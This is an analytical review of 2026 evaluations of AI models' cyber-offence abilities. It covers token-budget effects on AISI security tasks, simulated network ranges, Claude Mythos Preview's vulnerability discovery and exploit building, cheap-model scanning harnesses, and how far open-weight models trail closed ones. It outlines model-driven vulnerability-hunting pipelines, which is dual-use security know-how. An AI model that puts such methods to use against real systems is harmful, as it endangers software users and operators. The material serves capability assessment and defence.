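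The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. When AISI described the suite in the spring, the longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also said that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

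The 2-hour figure may be too low. For the July estimates, AISI cut off the success rates at each token count, which appears to mean that a run succeeding after 5 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million. A model actually held to 2.5 million might have used fewer tokens. In AISI's earlier tests, which imposed a 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. That is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours, unless the model did worse on shorter tasks. If the low-budget horizons are too short, the table overstates the effect of extra tokens.

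### Longer tasks need more tokens

To explain why small budgets hold back strong models in particular, AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task. It had data on 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. The relationship was approximately a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^k,

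where c is a constant and k is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With k = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With k = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A strong model would have had its greatest advantage on those tasks, so a low token limit caps its score. Under this power law, a budget 20 times as large should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The estimated frontier horizon grew only sevenfold, which suggests that many of the remaining failures came from limits in the models' abilities rather than a shortage of tokens.

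AISI's rounded examples don't fit the formula well. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with k = 1 the tokens should increase by a factor of 2,400, but in the examples they increase by a factor of roughly a million. The exponent may also be too high, because many models solve the short tasks and only a few solve the long ones, which gives the short tasks more chances of a solution that uses unusually few tokens.

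Human time is also a rough guide to how many tokens an individual task uses. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, 0.32, between token use and human ratings of difficulty on 500 software tasks. About 7% of the tasks people rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, which makes an overall trend easier to see.

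Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that one would expect a roughly linear relationship anyway, because a long software project requires more code than a short one, whoever writes it. Some tokens are needed just to carry out a large task, while others make up for a lack of skill, and only the second kind can help a weak model match a strong one. AISI's power law mostly concerns the first kind, so it explains why frontier models need large budgets but gives no reason to expect a weaker model to catch up by using the same amount.

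### Simulated company networks

In March 2026, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues described AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

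No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million and counted only complete successes would have shown no difference between the models. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

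McFadyen and colleagues compared how many steps five models completed on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving at a low step count. Three newer models were still improving near the token limit, so their lead over Sonnet was still growing. Mythos Preview, the newest, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost of the runs:

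| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

More spending closed the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra but widened the gap between those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run had stopped at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded about half the time and GPT-6 Astra less often. With enough money for every run to finish, both succeeded every time. Sol's success rate stayed at zero, and the table doesn't show whether it would have succeeded with a much larger budget.

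The tests measured what the models can do under favourable conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

### Evidence against a general widening

In preliminary results, METR found almost no benefit from a larger token budget on its software tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 8 million tokens per task. Because the score had not clearly levelled off, METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. According to a July note on measuring ability (METR, 2026), its original time-horizon research had also used limits high enough for success rates to level off.

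Opus 4.5 was also one of the models whose success on AISI's security tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and how the agents worked, not from the model. AISI's results on SWE-Bench Pro resemble METR's, with a gain of only 0.3 points between 16 and 30 million tokens. An agent can also stop before it uses its full budget. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, then submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. On the public benchmarks, AISI prompted its agents to reconsider after every answer, which gave them more opportunity to use the remaining tokens.

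Newer models gain faster on some kinds of task but not others. McFadyen and colleagues compared how steeply each model's scores rose as the token budget grew, once the model had begun to solve tasks. On AISI's security tasks, newer models' scores almost always rose more steeply. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the correlation they report implies that the newer model gained faster in 12 of the 15 pairs of models. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, steepness had little or no relationship to release date.

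When the researchers replaced one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, average scores rose on all five public benchmarks, including from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Older models tended to gain more than newer ones on every benchmark. Splitting the same budget into separate attempts therefore narrowed the gap between generations, assuming a perfect verifier could identify the successful run. Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since newer models solved more tasks in the single run. But some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, probably because each run was too short.

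AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task on any attempt, and each makes five attempts, the newer one will solve it less often than the older one 38% of the time. More attempts per task would show which declines are real. An older model can still be the better choice for a particular job even if newer models are better on average.

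### Newer models and larger models

AISI's sweeps compare successive frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. They show newer models pulling away from older ones on some tasks, but they don't show the same for large models over small ones released at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, and AISI tested no small open-weight models. Sonnet 4.5 belongs to a cheaper line than Opus, but it was also the oldest model tested on The Last Ones, so its early plateau could be due to its age, its size or both.

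A model can also improve without getting larger. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better on the security tests and was the first model to complete both ranges, most likely because the same model had been trained further. If training also explains much of why models have become better at using long runs, small models could gain the same ability later. Inkling 2 Small improved greatly on long coding tasks after such training, which suggests that they can, at least in part, although this "small" model has 594 billion parameters.

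To separate the effect of size from that of release date, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day. The 120-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much computation to train as the 20-billion one. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast per additional token as the smaller model's. The smaller model gained faster on a customer-service benchmark. In general, the larger model gained more per token on harder benchmarks, perhaps because the smaller one could already do well on the easier ones.

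Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by release date and found no consistent change over time in how fast scores rose with more tokens. Newer models started from higher scores, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. The data came mainly from benchmarks of questions and short problems, and each trend line combined different models. The finding is compatible with the steeper curves on AISI's security tasks, where agents work for hours and get clear feedback, but it is a reason not to assume that curves are also steeper on other tasks.

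The gpt-oss results are more direct evidence about size, though they cover only one pair of models and far smaller budgets than AISI's. To find out whether a budget of 50 million tokens widens the gap between small and large models, an evaluator would need to run models of both sizes, released at the same time, on the same long tasks with the same tools and number of attempts.

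## Small models and the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found

Some evidence about small models in security work comes from a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find old flaws in widely used software and write working exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw). It therefore limited access to the model. Within days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could recognise the same flaws.

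*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. Each copy of the model worked on a machine cut off from the internet, with a program's source code and a running version of the program. The researchers asked it, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers then assigned each copy a different file, starting with the highest ratings. The copies read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions and wrote reports. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

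A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that takes full control of a server, without human help after the initial request.

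Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

### Four stages of the work

Finding a usable flaw has four stages: choosing where to look, recognising the flaw, rejecting false alarms and proving that an attacker could exploit what is left. Success at one stage is weak evidence that a model can do the whole job, because the chances of success at each stage multiply. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of three stages and 1% of the time at the fourth completes the job about 0.7% of the time.

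Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, divides the work in much the same way but adds a stage for repairing the flaw. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that small models can already do much of the early work and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers agree.

### Eight models and one function

Fort first tested whether models could recognise the flaw in FreeBSD. He gave eight models the one function that contains it, explained where the function's data comes from, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. The eight also included a large model, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and a closed one, Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

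The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though the prompt hinted at the behaviour behind it. Only gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the flaw fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After a reader found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort tested six of the models on that function three times each. They falsely reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

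Fort also told the models which of FreeBSD's defences didn't apply and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. They suggested plausible approaches, but none found the one Mythos Preview had used, and nobody tried their ideas. The test therefore left out the first and last stages of the work.

### A whole kernel for under $100

About a week later, Fort's *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, a simple program that passes every file in a codebase to a cheap model, so the model never has to choose where to look. The model first writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters. In a second call, it looks for flaws, with worked examples of common types in its prompt. It then reviews each candidate over several rounds, with text searches of the rest of the code, and gives a verdict in a final call. It never runs the software.

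Three open-weight models took both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, first with the function alone and then with nano-analyzer on the complete file of 1,653 lines:

| Model | Found flaw, function alone | Found flaw, whole file | No false alarm after repair, function alone | No false alarm after repair, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
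| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With nano-analyzer, the models missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms about it. Three runs per model are too few to give reliable rates. The last column also leaves out any false alarms about other parts of the file, which a person would still have to check.

Fort then ran the program on the FreeBSD operating system's kernel, or core, using GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model in its family. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's size. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the model's own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest by confidence, with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The FreeBSD scan, a similar scan of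 OpenBSD and the model comparisons cost less than $100 in total.

This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws in a large codebase without being told where to look. But the $100 paid for less work than Anthropic's $20,000, which also covered running the software to test suspected flaws. Fort also tried the method on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and there were some that no model found.

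### The same program on models that run at home

clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which both run on a single consumer graphics card. The author, who sells a course on this kind of work, scanned the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contains the flaw.

Both models appeared to miss the flaw. Gemma described a safety check that the code doesn't contain and dismissed the flaw before the review stage. gpt-oss-20b flagged it, but its three reviews came out as uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the program dropped it.

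Both misses were atypical. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and gpt-oss-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14 repeats. Someone who ran each model once would have wrongly concluded that neither could do the task. However, these repeats covered only one stage for each model and started from the file or finding that clearbluejar already knew was right, so they don't give a success rate for the whole process.

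False alarms were the more persistent problem. Gemma's original scan ended with 30 findings. clearbluejar checked all of them against the code and found one real defect, which was unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. The gpt-oss-20b scan ended with 21 findings of similar quality. At Gemma's rate, a scan of 35,000 files would leave 21,000 findings, but that estimate is probably too high, because code that handles network data looks more suspicious than most, and Fort's scan of the whole kernel left only hundreds.

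clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to 4. When clearbluejar gave the new filter the real FreeBSD finding separately, it kept it in five out of five runs. The whole project cost about $12. The filter may do worse on other code, because its author designed it after reading the false alarms it had to remove. Still, the small models improved by doing more computation of their own, without help from a larger one.

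### Did selecting the code remove the hard part?

Critics object that AISLE's first test skipped most of the search. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, points out that Fort gave the models the relevant code and strong hints, and that none of them built an exploit. It adds that the FreeBSD flaw, unlike the OpenBSD one, is a textbook case that models have probably seen many times in training.

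Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five models eight attempts at each flaw with a simple prompt. Given the complete FreeBSD file, no model fully explained the flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest, identifying the right function and partly explaining the flaw in two attempts. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven, but only after reporting a different problem. When Semgrep supplied just the function, both models partly explained the flaw in all eight attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six.

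Narrowing the search makes the task much easier. But the large models failed on the whole file too, so Semgrep's test doesn't show that small models are worse at searching. The test also used simpler prompts than nano-analyzer, which found the flaw in the same file in all three runs with GPT-5.4. And Semgrep gave full credit only if the flaw was a model's main finding, while nano-analyzer can report many findings per file.

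Fort replies to the critics that any well-designed system narrows the search before analyzing code in detail, and that Anthropic's did so by ranking files. The comparison is only partly fair, because Mythos Preview still had to find the right function within a file, without a hint about the flaw. The follow-up is a stronger answer, since nano-analyzer used whole files and general prompts. It answers the objection for the FreeBSD flaw but not for the OpenBSD one, which Fort doesn't report finding that way.

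The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, doubts that a weak model could ever find the OpenBSD flaw, however many times it tries. In his view, extra attempts soon stop producing new ideas, and the model's intelligence then limits what it can find. He tried gpt-oss-120b and concluded that weak models flag suspicious-looking code without understanding how several harmless-looking problems combine into a serious one. Fort gave the same model top marks for its explanation, but his prompt contained a hint. Both could be right if the chance of success per attempt is close to zero without the hint and much higher with it.

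antirez also suggests that a somewhat stronger model may report the OpenBSD flaw less often, because it makes fewer unfounded guesses. If so, simply counting how often each model flags the code would make the weaker model look better.

### Many cheap scans or one expensive scan

Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn’t matter for us* gives success rates and costs for repeated scans. Hacktron, which sells automated code scanning, tested models on two newly discovered flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls who can log in to other software. Before the models started, Hacktron's system had mapped the code and gathered documentation.

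| Model | Flaw A found | Flaw B found | Findings per scan | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $2.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | $7.30 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as Opus for less than a twentieth of the cost. Hacktron cautions that it often used Flash Lite during development, so its prompts may suit that model unusually well.

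GPT-5.4 nano is a better test of repetition. With a 10% chance of finding flaw A per scan, 20 scans would find it at least once 88% of the time and cost $56, $23 less than one scan by Opus. But they would produce about 1,560 findings, compared with 260 from Opus. Even if half of nano's findings were duplicates, the saving would disappear once checking each finding cost more than about 4 cents. Hacktron measured only how often the models found the flaws, before any checking, and says large models are more accurate at checking complex flaws.

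The results also show that better information in the prompt can raise a small model's chance of success where repeated attempts alone would be slow or useless. Flaw A is dangerous only when oauth2-proxy runs alongside another server in a particular way. Of the prompts Hacktron compared, only the successful one described that setup.

### Recognising flaws and rejecting false alarms

Later tests support the view that cheaper models can compete at recognising some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) tested models on 144 confirmed access-control flaws, which let users reach data that isn't theirs. Claude Mythos found 13.9% of them, and 80.0% of its reports were correct. The open-weight GLM 5.2 found 16.0%, with 82.6% of its reports correct, for $4.29 per run. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed model, found 34.5% for $3.35.

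GLM 5.2's lead is about three flaws, and the test conditions differed. Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored that product's reports by a different method. The system around a model can also matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three systems as in the worst.

The same caution applies to AISLE's successes with its own product. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Fort reports that AISLE then found six more flaws in curl. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three each of FreeBSD's eight security advisories in April 2026. Because AISLE uses a range of models, these results support its claim about the surrounding system but don't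 show that small models are enough.

Mythos Preview's advantage at rejecting false alarms is plausible but hard to measure. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 90.8%. That rate is far higher than Gemma's one in 30, but Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the rest may be less reliable. Tenable, another security vendor, describes the model's output as noisy in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* and says it needed heavy checking.

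Mythos Preview also had a better verifier. Anthropic's agents could run the software with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. Opus 4.6 had earlier used that tool to report 112 findings in Firefox, all of them real. nano-analyzer could check findings only with the model's judgment and text searches. Some of the small models' false alarms therefore came from not having the tool, and a fair comparison would let them run the software too.

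To use such a tool, however, a model has to carry out a long investigation. On the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes trying this with open-weight models. Z.AI's GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and built a test that confirmed it. It averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Claude Opus or Sonnet, and cost about $30, roughly as much as Sonnet. Provos then used Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was. A smaller Qwen model couldn't run the process.

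### Building a working exploit

The evidence that a stronger model is needed is clearest at the last stage, developing an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. With the same software and a limit of 300 turns, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, while the other models never did. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but university researchers led the development of the benchmarks.

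Cloudflare saw the same difference on its own code. Other frontier models found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview and explained why they mattered, but stopped before combining them into a working exploit.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found no such clear jump in the ability to discover flaws. Companies with access to the model did report far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, so the companies may have searched more.

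These comparisons are between Mythos Preview and other large models, and neither Fort nor clearbluejar had a small model build a working exploit. Small models might still be able to build simple exploits if they had tools and many attempts. But Opus 4.6 had tools and several hundred attempts on Firefox and succeeded only twice, which suggests that repetition can't easily replace ability in building exploits.

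The ability to build exploits also affects the earlier stages, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can build one can check its own most serious findings, while the user of a weaker model needs a person or a stronger model to check them. That favours splitting the work, with a cheap model reading every file and a stronger one investigating the few dozen most promising findings.

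## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anthropic could limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because it had not released the weights. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Security teams can therefore use the release lag to estimate how long they have before a model like today's best closed ones is available to anyone with enough hardware. Estimates of the lag from 2026 range from two to eight months, partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they count the time differently.

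### Three ways of counting

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index, an Artificial Analysis scale that allows comparisons over several years. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

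At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December. These figures depend on what counts as the launch. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Counting from that date would reduce its lag from 64 days to 53.

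Epoch AI's four-month average covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, not only launch days, which tends to make the measured lag longer. Suppose an open-weight model is 60 days behind at launch and remains the best open-weight model available for 120 days. Its lag grows to 180 days by the end of that period, so it averages four months even though it was two months at launch.

Two other parts of Epoch AI's method shorten the lag. First, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates both models' results, and it counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. Second, as Epoch AI words the rule, the lag starts on the last day the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one, while Raschka starts it on the first day a closed model reached the open model's score. If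 closed model A comes out on 1 January, a much better closed model B on 1 April, and an open model equal to A on 1 May, the lag is four months by Raschka's rule and one month by Epoch AI's.

The third measure covers only hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed models that performed most like it and counts the months between their releases. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

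### Two months or eight for the same model

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the counting rule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result.

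| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

In the first two rows, both models are near the maximum. CAISI's overall measure reduces this ceiling effect. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the chance of success comes as close as possible to

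1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A task that every model passes provides little information about θ, so the estimate depends mostly on tasks that some models fail. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles and PortBench are also private, so developers can't train on them. Epoch AI writes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. It therefore thinks its own four-month estimate may be too low. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so none of these estimates include them.

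Two tests disagree widely about how far open-weight models trailed OpenAI's o1 models. Raschka's 130 days run from the release of o1-preview in September 2024, so by that index DeepSeek-R1 had caught up with it by January 2025. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that no open-weight model had matched o1's advance after 11 months.

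### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on security tasks

AISI tested the two open-weight models it considered most likely to outperform the others. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks. Of these tasks, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro's score between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Matching it to GPT-5 instead would lengthen its lag to more than eight months.

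Each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, instead of 2.5 million per attempt. This suggests that the lower limit had not held the closed models back relative to the open ones. On these tasks, the open-weight models apparently used the extra tokens as well as closed models four or five months older.

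The gap to the frontier could still have widened if the newest closed models gained more from the extra tokens than GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did. AISI reports only that the matches didn't change, and doesn't give the scores at 50 million tokens.

The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in security even when it was new. The upper end of AISI's 4-to-7-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on this network.

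AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on the 70 narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks. The curves also can't show why a model stalls, which may be because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the difference suggests that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well than closed ones.

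### What the runs cost

| | Run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The right-hand column compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, each pair on a different set of tasks. AISI ran the open models through third-party providers but calculated their costs from the developers' advertised prices.

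V4-Pro's tokens were about 71 times cheaper than Opus's, but its solutions were only about 45 times cheaper, which suggests that it used about 60% more tokens per task. GLM-5.2 seems to have used about a quarter fewer tokens per task than Opus 4.6. Both estimates assume that the models had similar ratios of input to output tokens.

V4-Pro's low cost comes mostly from DeepSeek's discount on cached input. In April, DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million cached input tokens, compared with $1.74 per million new ones.

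One Opus run costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. If 2% of V4-Pro runs got past the point where the others stall, 71 runs would have a 76% chance of including at least one that did.

Opus is also an expensive model to compare with. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar overall ability, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Most of the saving in AISI's comparison therefore comes from replacing a flagship with a cheaper model, and much of it can also be had by switching to a cheaper closed model.

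### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, and Kimi K3's first success came only about three months later. But the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The difference was larger on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but neither gained full control in any of the cases, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

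Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to missing security knowledge. The successful run on The Last Ones fits this explanation, but Kimi K3's failure to reach the highest level on ExploitBench fits it less well.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Neither model completed the hardest network.

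K3.1 Pro was two months behind closed models on Raschka's general index at launch but about five months behind on hacking. Part of the difference may be deliberate, because Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

### Did larger budgets narrow the lag?

The lag may not have narrowed outside security. Epoch AI's estimate has risen by a month since October 2025, when it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw a steady gap of about six months and expected it to stay at six to nine. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. AISI's own security tests show the clearest narrowing, but they cover only a few leading models in each period.

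Using more tokens at inference can't alone explain that narrowing, because AISI gives open and closed models the same budget. A larger budget would help open models catch up only if they gained more from it than closed models did, but they matched the same closed models at both budgets. Training is the more likely cause, including training that teaches a model to use a long run well.

The newer open-weight models also appear to need less training computation to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Better training methods could explain the difference, but so could learning from stronger models.

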